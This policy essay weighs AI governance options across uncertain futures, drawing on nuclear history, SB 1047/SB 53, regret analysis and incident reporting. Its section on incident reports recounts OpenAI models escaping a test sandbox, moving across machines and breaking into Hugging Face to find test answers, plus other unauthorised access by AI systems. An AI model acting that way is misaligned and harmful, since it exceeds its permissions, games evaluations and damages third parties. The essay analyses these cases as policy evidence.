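Scientists began working to control nuclear energy even earlier, before anyone had built a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the American project and negotiate controls. In March 1946, a group that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the bomb's design, proposed a United Nations authority that would own all the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear facility. Under the plan, the United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

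President Truman's negotiator, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a tougher version to the United Nations that June. The Soviet Union would lose its veto over punishments, and it would have to allow a survey of its resources before the Americans revealed anything comparable. Five days later the Soviet delegate proposed the opposite order, with states first destroying all their atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

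The scientists influenced the American government. Within two years of Bohr's warning, international control was official policy, which Zaidi and Dafoe credit partly to the scientists and partly to public horror at the bomb and the war. Officials' sincerity is less clear. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* describes the policy as a serious attempt, but one historian cited by Zaidi and Dafoe thinks Baruch may have designed it as propaganda. Soviet interest was never strong. When foreign ministers met in Moscow in December 1945, the Soviets put atomic energy last on a long agenda, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

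Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had so many causes that removing one or two would not have saved the plan. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years and saw little reason to give it up. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked like a threat to Stalin. The plan would probably have failed even with better American policymaking. There is little sign that the attempt made the arms race worse, because both countries kept building throughout the talks.

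Supporters of a treaty on superintelligence face a similar problem with inspections. But Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the nuclear case is only one example, and that AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that mostly make control harder. Private companies build AI, its dangers are less obvious than those of nuclear weapons were after Hiroshima, and outsiders can't detect a training run the way they can detect a nuclear test.

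### The Bletchley summit and Britain's institute

Researchers in Oxford, Cambridge and London had been talking to British officials about advanced AI for years before ChatGPT. In September 2021 the government said in its National AI Strategy that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence seriously. But when ministers announced a taskforce on AI in April 2023, they talked at least as much about building AI in Britain and getting more people to use it as about its risks.

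The emphasis changed within two months. In May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Six days later all three signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June Sunak announced a summit on AI safety. He also appointed Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. Hogarth, an investor, had recently published an article calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI". At Bletchley Park in November, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that frontier AI might do catastrophic harm. Several companies agreed to let governments test models before release, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute.

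ChatGPT's release explains much of the timing. Amodei recalls that before AI's effects were visible, most policymakers saw it as something like a new consumer app or cryptocurrency. Sunak also wanted Britain to matter in an industry that American and Chinese companies dominated. Neither explains why he set up a team to test AI for biological weapons and loss-of-control risks, when most governments that had seen ChatGPT did not. The most likely explanation is that Britain had people who had studied those dangers and could advise him and join the team. The advisory board, for example, included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. We can be fairly confident that earlier work shaped the institute, but much less confident that it caused the government's interest.

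The summit had less effect on law. Sunak said beforehand that Britain would not rush to regulate, and he left office in July 2024 without giving the institute binding powers. The international agreement did not last long either. At the next summit of this size, in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration, and Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute that week. But the team kept working under a new prime minister from another party.

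### The fight over SB 1047

In California, advocates asked for a binding law right away. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that had organised the statement on extinction. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes and let the Attorney General sue those who did not.

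Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up funder Y Combinator campaigned hard against it, and some opponents claimed that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee how others would misuse their models. Wiener replied that the criminal penalty was for lying to the state, and he later removed it anyway. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies supported the bill, as did Elon Musk. After amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed it comfortably in August.

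Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they would be used in risky settings, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill from Wiener that relied mainly on transparency.

The link between the two bills is clearer than any in the other three cases, because Senator Wiener wrote both and drew on the expert report Newsom had requested for the second. It is less clear whether he was right to start with the more demanding bill. Perhaps SB 1047 made SB 53 look moderate, or perhaps he could have passed something like SB 53 in 2024, a year sooner and without making so many enemies. AI also improved a great deal between the two votes, which was enough to change Ball's mind.

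### Shaping the terrain first

In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht gives a reason to postpone fights like this one. He expects a gap, probably of some years, between the widespread use of human-level AI and superintelligence. By that time, he thinks, AI will have disrupted politics so much that governments will consider drastic measures, some wise and others disastrous. He also expects that until then, officials won't take proposals about superintelligence seriously and nobody will know enough to write good ones. In his view, people who worked out specific proposals early attracted attention, were easy to misunderstand and mostly produced ideas that turned out not to apply. He gives no examples, so this last claim is hard to check.

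For now, Leicht would improve the conditions under which governments will make those decisions. He wants researchers to work with unions and political parties on job losses, because whoever suggests sensible measures first may head off worse ones. He also wants wider access to frontier AI, so that fewer countries feel threatened by it. Officials need good information, and he suggests that some people who worry about AI take government jobs.

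The nuclear cases partly support him. In 1946 a crisis made a radical proposal respectable, as he would predict, but relations between the two powers were too bad for it to work. In 1991 the people with the knowledge and contacts were already in place. But Carter also had a specific recommendation ready, and without one the senators might have spent the last days of the session working out what to propose. Someone has to work out the details before the opportunity comes, even if nobody campaigns for them yet.

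Leicht's plan also depends on forecasts. He says his argument does not apply if human-level AI leads to superintelligence very quickly, because the period between the two, when he expects governments to act, would hardly exist. Shaping the terrain can also do harm. Leicht thinks wide access to frontier AI would calm international politics, but supporters of nonproliferation want to prevent such access.

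### Drawing officials into a race

The best-known warning that fed an arms race is the letter Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in August 1939. The physicist Leo Szilard, who drafted it with him, feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Germany never came close, but the United States built the bomb and dropped two on Japan. Szilard had campaigned against using them without warning. The letter probably mattered less than people think. Roosevelt's officials responded with a small committee and $6,000 for experiments, and most historians give more weight to a 1941 British study that showed a bomb was practical.

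More recently, in November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence. Five months earlier, Aschenbrenner had predicted such a project in an essay that also warned about losing control of superintelligence. The commission's wording suggests that the essay may have influenced it, but a commission whose job is to watch China might well have reached the idea on its own.

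Governments had other reasons to race. China announced in 2017 that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030. Berger and Oehlsen write that governments began prioritizing AI competitiveness and chips after the release of ChatGPT, which they did not need safety advocates to explain. Berger and Oehlsen also think it very important that democracies stay ahead of authoritarian states, so some funders of safety work share part of the officials' motive.

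### When predicted dates pass

"Eschatological AI Policy Is Very Difficult" (Clark, 2025), an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in *Import AI 410*, describes how such warnings can sound to an official. (Eschatology is the study of the end of the world.) Clark imagines a senior policymaker who is already worrying about a war in Europe, rising prices and terrorist plots. An earnest young person with a PhD tells her that something like a god will arrive within two years and may kill everyone. When she asks other experts, some tell her that AI is mostly hype, and others that it is very important and she should leave it alone.

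Everything a policymaker might do about AI has drawbacks. Export controls anger a large industry, and a new institute needs staff or money that other people wanted. If she negotiates voluntary promises, the companies will send more people than she has, and they will know more about the technology. To pass a law, she would have to call in most of her political favours. If she does all this and it works, she will have prevented or delayed a disaster that most voters never expected, and her adviser will tell her it was the bare minimum.

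An official who accepted these burdens because of a two-year forecast has good reason to feel cheated if it hasn't come true by the third year. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes in the United States killed more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false alarms, presumably because residents had stopped listening. Something similar may have begun in AI policy. In August 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said the "doomer narratives" had been wrong because no company had pulled away from the others in the way some people had predicted.

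But the damage did not last long. Eight months later the same administration was asking Anthropic to limit access to Mythos, because officials could see what the model did. Lost credibility matters most before officials can see such capabilities, when early engagement has to rely on forecasts.

Predictions that err in the other direction can do more harm. In September 1944 two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, advised that other countries could catch up on the atomic bomb within four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the uranium, and officials preferred his more comfortable forecast. The Soviet Union tested a bomb five years after Bush and Conant gave their advice, which surprised most American intelligence analysts.

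### Partisan division

If one party adopts a cause, the other may reject it for that reason. Zaidi and Dafoe think this hurt the attempt to put the bomb under international control. In 1946 Congress was also deciding whether soldiers or civilians should run America's nuclear programme. Republicans and conservatives tended to side with the military, which also opposed international control, so the two disputes merged. Scientists who might have improved the international plan spent much of that year lobbying on the domestic bill. Truman chose Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations largely because conservatives in Congress would accept him, and soon regretted it.

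AI policy has had a milder version of this problem. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which they said imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", and Trump repealed it in his first week. But presidents often revoke their predecessors' orders, and this one also dealt with civil rights and other subjects on which the parties already disagreed. Other disputes over AI policy have not followed party lines. Nancy Pelosi, a California Democrat and former Speaker of the House, opposed SB 1047, which one Democrat wrote and another vetoed. In 2025 the Senate voted almost unanimously to drop the moratorium on state AI laws.

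Berger and Oehlsen say it is a mistake to treat safety as a partisan matter, and they try to keep their funder's work bipartisan. Nunn also sought bipartisan support when he chose to work with Lugar, whose standing among Republicans he thought essential. This may be harder now, because when one party's base loves a proposal, such as a ban on superintelligence, the other party's politicians tend to avoid it.

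### Organised opposition

A visible campaign can also alert the people who stand to lose from it. In August 2025, less than a year after the SB 1047 veto, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman were among the backers of Leading the Future, a new political fund that opposed what it regarded as excessive regulation. It started with more than $100 million to spend on elections. Meta announced its own fund soon after.

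These companies may have learned from SB 1047 that they needed to organise, but it is at least as likely that they would have done so anyway, since an industry worth trillions of dollars usually lobbies even when unprovoked. Most of the AI bills before American states that year were also unrelated to catastrophic risk.

The new spending has not always succeeded. California passed SB 53 a month after Leading the Future began, and New York enacted its own law on frontier models that December, though Governor Kathy Hochul first insisted on weakening it. Safety advocates have found rich allies too. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a political group that supports regulation. The donation helps the advocates but makes them more dependent on a company they want governments to regulate.

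### What better evidence would look like

We cannot estimate how often early engagement works from four cases, especially since people remember these four because they were important. Muehlhauser chose Nunn-Lugar because its effect was so large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that foundations fund 200 efforts to influence governments, of which five succeed, five do harm and 190 change nothing. If historians write about all the successes and only one of the harmful efforts, a reader will conclude that five in six efforts succeed, when only one in 40 does.

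Funders could reduce this bias by keeping a public register. Before each campaign or series of briefings, they would record what they wanted officials to do and how likely officials were to do it anyway. Several years later, an independent researcher would interview the officials, including those who had ignored the advice, and compare early drafts of laws with the advocates' proposals. Soskis, by contrast, had to rely largely on the recollections of people who were proud of the result.

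In an experiment published in 2021, the economist Jonas Hjort and his colleagues randomly chose which Brazilian mayors to invite to a session about research on reminder letters for taxpayers. Towns whose mayors attended became about 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. This is encouraging for anyone who briefs officials, but unlike a law on frontier AI, the letters were cheap, uncontroversial and already known to work.

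Organisations that train legislative staff on AI could run a similar trial whenever they have more applicants than places. They would choose among equally qualified applicants by lottery, then track which bills were written or supported by the offices of those who got places and those who didn't. Within a few years they would know whether the training changed what legislators did. They would need another way to find out whether the changes were good.

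## Which policy work keeps its value across different futures?

Officials and funders can't test every AI policy before choosing one, so they need another way to compare policies whose value depends on an unknown future. Analysts at RAND described such a method in 2003 for problems such as sustainable development.

### Choosing by regret

In robust decision making, as Lempert and colleagues describe it, analysts use computers to generate hundreds or even millions of possible futures. They estimate how well each policy would do in each future and look for one that does reasonably well in nearly all of them. They measure this by regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future. For example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day leads to much less regret than leaving it at home in a storm.

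Imagine three futures. In the first, a few laboratories build powerful AI with enormous amounts of computation. In the second, powerful AI is cheap and spreads widely. In the third, progress is slow. A government can license developers according to how much computation they use, build its capacity to collect reports and test models, or do nothing. The table shows an invented score for each choice in each future, with the regret in brackets.

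| | Few compute-heavy laboratories | Cheap, widespread AI | Slow progress | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing by compute | 10 (0) | −4 (8) | −3 (4) | 8 |
| Reporting and testing capacity | 6 (4) | 4 (0) | 1 (0) | 4 |
| Doing nothing | 0 (10) | 0 (4) | 0 (1) | 10 |

Licensing is the best option if a few laboratories dominate, because officials can find them. If AI is cheap to build, licences miss most dangerous developers and hold back some useful ones, so doing nothing would be better. Capacity is never more than 4 units below the best choice. The statistician Leonard Savage discussed a rule, now called minimax regret, that picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. Here, that option is capacity.

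The safer choice, capacity, can have a lower expected value. Suppose the odds are 70% for a few dominant laboratories, 20% for cheap AI and 10% for slow progress. The expected value of licensing is then (0.7 × 10) − (0.2 × 4) − (0.1 × 3) = 5.9 units, and that of capacity is (0.7 × 6) + (0.2 × 4) + (0.1 × 1) = 5.1. An official who trusts those odds should choose licensing. But if cheap AI stays twice as likely as slow progress, licensing has the higher expected value only when the chance of a few dominant laboratories is above 62.5%. Hardly anyone could show that the right figure is 70% rather than 55%, which is a good reason to consider regret as well.

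Savage's rule has serious faults, several of which Lempert and his co-authors list. One is that a single unlikely future with enormous stakes can decide the result. Suppose the list also included a future in which people would lose control of AI unless the government licensed it, and licensing scored 100 there, capacity 20 and doing nothing 0. The worst regrets would become 8 for licensing, 80 for capacity and 100 for doing nothing, so licensing would win even if the chance of that future were one in a million. Supporters of a halt would want such a future on the list. Narayanan and Kapoor might add one in which licensing gives a single company control of a technology that everyone needs. Savage recommended the rule for cases where everybody agrees that, under some option, even the largest loss would be acceptably small, and people who fear extinction don't think AI is such a case.

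Lempert and his colleagues therefore use regret less mechanically. They take a promising policy, search for futures in which it fails, and let the people responsible decide whether those failures are acceptable. They also prefer policies that change as people learn. When they tested strategies for sustainable development, they found that no fixed strategy was robust. The most successful strategy set an environmental target but relaxed it if the costs grew too high.

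A robust policy need not be mild. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares climate policies across 100 versions of the models economists use, and the policy with the smallest worst-case regret cuts emissions faster. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes similarly testing AI policies on thousands of scenarios. Climate modellers can draw on long records of temperatures and fuel prices, but anyone scoring AI policies would have to invent most of the numbers. For now, the method is more useful for making advocates explain how a measure would do in futures they don't expect than for scoring policies.

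### Incident reports and the attack on Hugging Face

Governments can require developers to publish information, which academics and journalists can check, or to send more sensitive information to a public office in confidence. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does both. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, developers must also publish a report on each frontier model before releasing it. They have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to its page on the law, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.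 The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

These duties are most useful if a few large companies lead. If AI is cheap and widespread, they cover a smaller share of the danger, but officials still learn what the best-funded developers have found. If progress is slow, companies will have done some unnecessary paperwork. The duties could do harm if a report leaked and helped an attacker, or if officials took silence from companies as proof that nothing had gone wrong.

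The second danger became real in July 2026. *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, from the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, reports that OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally stop them switched off. The models were in a test environment whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software. They found an unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers to their test. The models took more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

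SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. KQED explains that the duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law expressly excludes this kind of safety evaluation. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state agreed the attack fell below the threshold. According to the California State Assembly, late amendments had narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. The vetoed SB 1047 would probably have required a report, because it gave developers 72 hours to report a model that acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that clearly raised the risk of catastrophe.

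SB 53 covered none of the other incidents that came to light over the summer. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations, and Mission Local reported that Meta's systems had done the same to another organisation. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, but the public did not find out until Reuters reported it in September.

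Governments learned about the danger before anyone died from it, mainly because the victim was alert, reporters covered it and companies chose to speak. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. Governments might not have found out if the victim had been less careful or the developer less open. KQED pointed out that nobody in Sacramento or Washington knew how often models had escaped at companies that did not mention it.

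The European Union had better rules on paper. Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days. Winter and Bullock note that they must also provide far more detail about each model than the American state laws require. But the Commission could not enforce the Act's underlying duties until August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information more than five weeks after Hugging Face announced the breach.

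SB 53's drafters made the mistake of tying most of the reporting duty to the harm they feared most. They could have avoided the resulting gap without predicting autonomous hacking or knowing how AI would develop. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses as well as crashes, because near misses are much more common and often have the same causes. Similarly, a duty to report any unauthorised access to somebody else's systems, whether or not it did damage, would have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

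OpenAI itself asked for a broader law in August. It had opposed SB 53, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). It now wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Governor Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that the state had designed SB 53 to be updated. In November, *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), still listed getting enough information about serious incidents as something California had to do.

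Other states are copying California before it has fixed the problem. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks, citing New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Winshell (2025) compared California's law with New York's in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, and thought California had given up safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying. New York's governor later insisted on bringing her state's law closer to California's. RAISE still gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates a state office to oversee them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no track record yet. A shorter deadline will help only if the definition of an incident is broad enough.

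The public will learn little from individual reports, because the California Legislature's text exempts them from public records law. CalMatters (2025) notes that even the versions legislators see may leave out what companies call trade secrets. This protects sensitive details but makes it hard for voters to judge whether the law works. From 2027, the emergency office has to publish an anonymized annual summary, which should at least show whether companies are reporting anything.

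### Whistleblowers and auditors

SB 53 holds companies to their own published policies, but ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The state has to rely on news reports, tips from employees and the Attorney General's suspicions. Verification therefore requires either employees who are free to report violations or outsiders who are able to inspect the company.

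**Whistleblower protection** stops an employer from punishing staff who warn the government. Its value depends very little on how developers build AI, since an employee can report a stolen model or a falsified test whatever the method. It is less useful if dangerous AI comes from tiny teams, or if a company's AI does so much of the research that few people see the problem. Winter and Bullock accept that the protection could lead to some frivolous lawsuits, and that badly drafted rules might help employees take trade secrets.

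Whistleblower protection still has gaps. Winter and Bullock explain that California's SB 53 gives special protection only to employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks, so an engineer who discovered one by chance might not qualify. Late amendments also removed contractors. Since August 2026, the EU has protected people who report violations of the AI Act, but generally not those who report a danger that breaks no EU law. A bipartisan US bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover such dangers. Nobody can yet judge how well California's protection works, because the Attorney General's first summary of employees' reports is not due until 2027.

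**Independent audits** don't rely on an employee being brave enough to report a problem. Winter and Bullock want auditors to check both whether a company follows its safety policy and whether the policy is any good. The second check is essential because an auditor who checked only for compliance would have to approve a company that had rewritten its policy to permit what it was already doing. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development at certain danger points.

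Audits suit a world with a few large developers, because a small number of experts can inspect them all. They would be hard to carry out if thousands of small teams could build dangerous systems. Audits may also give the public false confidence if auditors depend on the companies they inspect for their income. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits, but SB 53 does not require them. California's new framework for independent testers is only months old.

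After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was working with the company on a fuller report, according to KQED. Hugging Face could compare that account with its own records of the intrusion, but it presumably had to rely on OpenAI to learn what had happened inside OpenAI's network. A law requiring audits could give an outsider access to OpenAI's records.

### Government testers and the people they need

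Governments can also test models. For instance, their staff try to get a model to help with a biological weapon or to break into a practice network, then tell the developer what they found. Winter and Bullock describe how the British and American institutes share results and sometimes test a model together before its release.

The companies have found at least some of this work useful. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that the American institute had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take control of systems the agent could access. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This is good evidence that government testers can find things a leading company has missed, though companies choose which of these cases to publicize.

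Government testers keep some of their value if AI is cheap and widespread, because they can download published models without permission. The American institute tested DeepSeek's models and reported in 2025 that agents built on them were much easier to hijack than agents built on American models. The institute belongs to a government that wants American AI to win, so outsiders should repeat such comparisons before relying on them. If progress is slow, testers will find less to worry about, and the main benefit of paying them will be reassurance. Testing could become useless if models learned to behave well only when somebody was watching.

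Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. A government team that removes a model's safeguards to test its capabilities takes the same risk, so it needs secure facilities before it runs more ambitious tests. It is reasonable to call government testing a no-regret policy only if the government also funds containment.

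**Hiring** limits all the other work. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that governments facing deep uncertainty need the capacity and resources to act early and to expand their response quickly. Both require people who understand the models. According to Winter and Bullock, Britain gives its AI institute roughly ten times as much money as the United States gives its own, and has made recruiting researchers from frontier laboratories one of the institute's performance targets. They say the EU and the United States still struggle to fill important posts. Procedures are slow in both, and the EU also faces pressure to balance the nationalities of its staff.

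Experts are useful in every future, but governments can't count on keeping them. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined the Californian office that receives incident reports, another has gone to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, has gone to OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge, but a government may train people who later argue against it, and officials hoping for a job at a company may be reluctant to offend it. Limits on moving straight from a regulator to a company it oversees would reduce the second problem but make recruiting harder.

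### Keeping thieves out and models in

A company can delay a dangerous model's release only while nobody has stolen it. Winter and Bullock propose security standards and suggest that governments share intelligence about foreign spies with AI companies. The Pentagon already requires certain contractors to meet cybersecurity standards. SB 53 is less strict. It requires a developer to describe in its framework how it protects unreleased weights, but does not set a minimum level of protection.

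Securing AI models is on the usual lists of safe recommendations, but its value depends more on forecasts than that of many of the others. It is extremely valuable if a few companies hold models that nobody else can build, but much less so if a rival can cheaply train an equally capable model six months later, or if the best models are public anyway. Strict secrecy could also keep out independent researchers, who need access to find faults. Even so, good security rarely does much harm, and a government can relax the rules later if they turn out to be unnecessary.

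The summer's incidents added another reason for it. Security teams usually focus on keeping intruders out, but OpenAI's models started inside its research network and worked their way out. The same precautions help in both cases. If each machine can reach only the few others it needs, and someone watches for unusual traffic, neither a thief nor a model can move around easily. A standard written only to prevent theft might leave out measures to keep models from getting out.

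### Defences that help without AI

The most widely useful measures are defences against dangers such as pandemics rather than regulations on AI, so they would help even if AI progress stopped tomorrow. Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments have long spent too little on such defences. Better ventilation in public buildings, for example, would slow the spread of a virus whether it came from a terrorist attack, a laboratory accident or an animal.

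One important defence in biology is for companies that make custom DNA to compare each order with sequences from known toxins and pathogens before filling it. But in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in Science that AI design tools could rewrite dangerous proteins so that screening software missed many of them. They worked with the software's makers on a fix, after which the programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Screening improved quickly only because well-intentioned researchers found the flaw first. People can also avoid screening by ordering from a company that doesn't do it.

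It is doubtful that the United States is ready for a biological attack. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises at RAND in which 119 participants, including senior officials and outside experts, responded to the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. In the scenario, the virus caused a pandemic while states and other groups raced to obtain similar weapons. The exercises exposed gaps in biological defence. Such exercises cost little to run and can reveal which decisions nobody is prepared to make, though they can't show how officials would behave in a real pandemic.

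Governments can fund hospitals and other public services to find and fix security flaws with the same AI tools that attackers will use. The Hugging Face attack supports this approach, because the company's own defences ended the intrusion after the developer and the law had failed to prevent it. But the models had already broken in, and many organisations have weaker security teams than Hugging Face.

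People who care mainly about competing with China can also support this work. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management should be central to a competitive national AI strategy. The main argument against this work is its cost, since a nation has far more hospitals and water systems to protect than it has AI companies. Defences designed for human attackers also might hardly slow down a superintelligence if one escaped human control.

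### Measures that need a particular forecast

Some advocates would still choose work that could have a larger effect in one future over work that keeps its value across many, and they may be right. But they should say which future they are counting on.

- **Licensing by compute** needs powerful AI to keep coming from large, visible training runs. It also needs the licensing agency to be able to tell a safe model from a dangerous one.
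- **Export controls on chips** need transformative AI to arrive while China still depends on foreign chips. If powerful AI needs few chips, the controls achieve little at any date.
- **Limits on open models** help if dangerous abilities first appear in models that others cannot soon reproduce. If a similar model will be available within months anyway, the limits gain only those months.

These measures are less risky if a government waits for signs of the future they suit before adopting them. In the invented example, suppose the government builds capacity now and adds licensing later only if a few laboratories come to dominate. It scores 9 in that future instead of 10 because the licences come late. If it fails to pass them in time, it scores 6, as it would with capacity alone. In the other two futures it never adds licences, so it still scores 4 and 1.

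With probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, this plan is worth 5.1 + 2.1*q* units, where *q* is the chance that the government adds the licences in time. Licensing at once is worth 5.9, so waiting is better if *q* is above about 38%. Even someone who expects the future that suits licensing should therefore prepare first if they think legislators will respond promptly to clear evidence. There is a sound reason to want licences now for anyone who thinks legislators will be paralysed or AI will move too fast for them.

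Researchers can raise *q* by drafting a licensing law in advance and agreeing on what evidence would justify it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AGI takes, and keep as many long-term options open as possible. A draft law that exists only in a think tank's report is hard to use in a crisis, so someone also has to persuade legislators to take it seriously beforehand.

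The measures compare roughly as follows.

| Measure | Few compute-heavy laboratories | Cheap, widespread AI | Slow progress | Main way it could fail or do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and incident reports | Very useful | Partly useful | Small cost | Definitions leave out the incidents that matter |
| Whistleblower protection | Very useful | Less useful for tiny teams | Small cost | Protects too few people |
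| Government testing | Very useful | Useful for published models | Modest cost | Models behave differently in tests, or escape from them |
| Expert hiring | Very useful | Very useful | Useful for other technology policy | Experts leave, or serve a bad government |
| Security of model weights | Very useful | Little use | Modest cost | Secrecy shuts out independent researchers |
| Independent audits | Very useful | Too many developers to inspect | Modest cost | Auditors approve weak policies |
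| Biological and cyber defences | Useful | Very useful | Still useful | High cost, or attackers adapt faster |
| Licensing by compute | Potentially very useful | Harmful on balance | Harmful on balance | Misses efficient developers and entrenches large ones |
| Export controls on chips | Useful for some years | Little use | May strengthen China's chip industry | Make a treaty harder to negotiate |
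| Limits on open models | Useful while others cannot catch up | Hard to enforce | Hold back research and competition | Leave control with a few companies |
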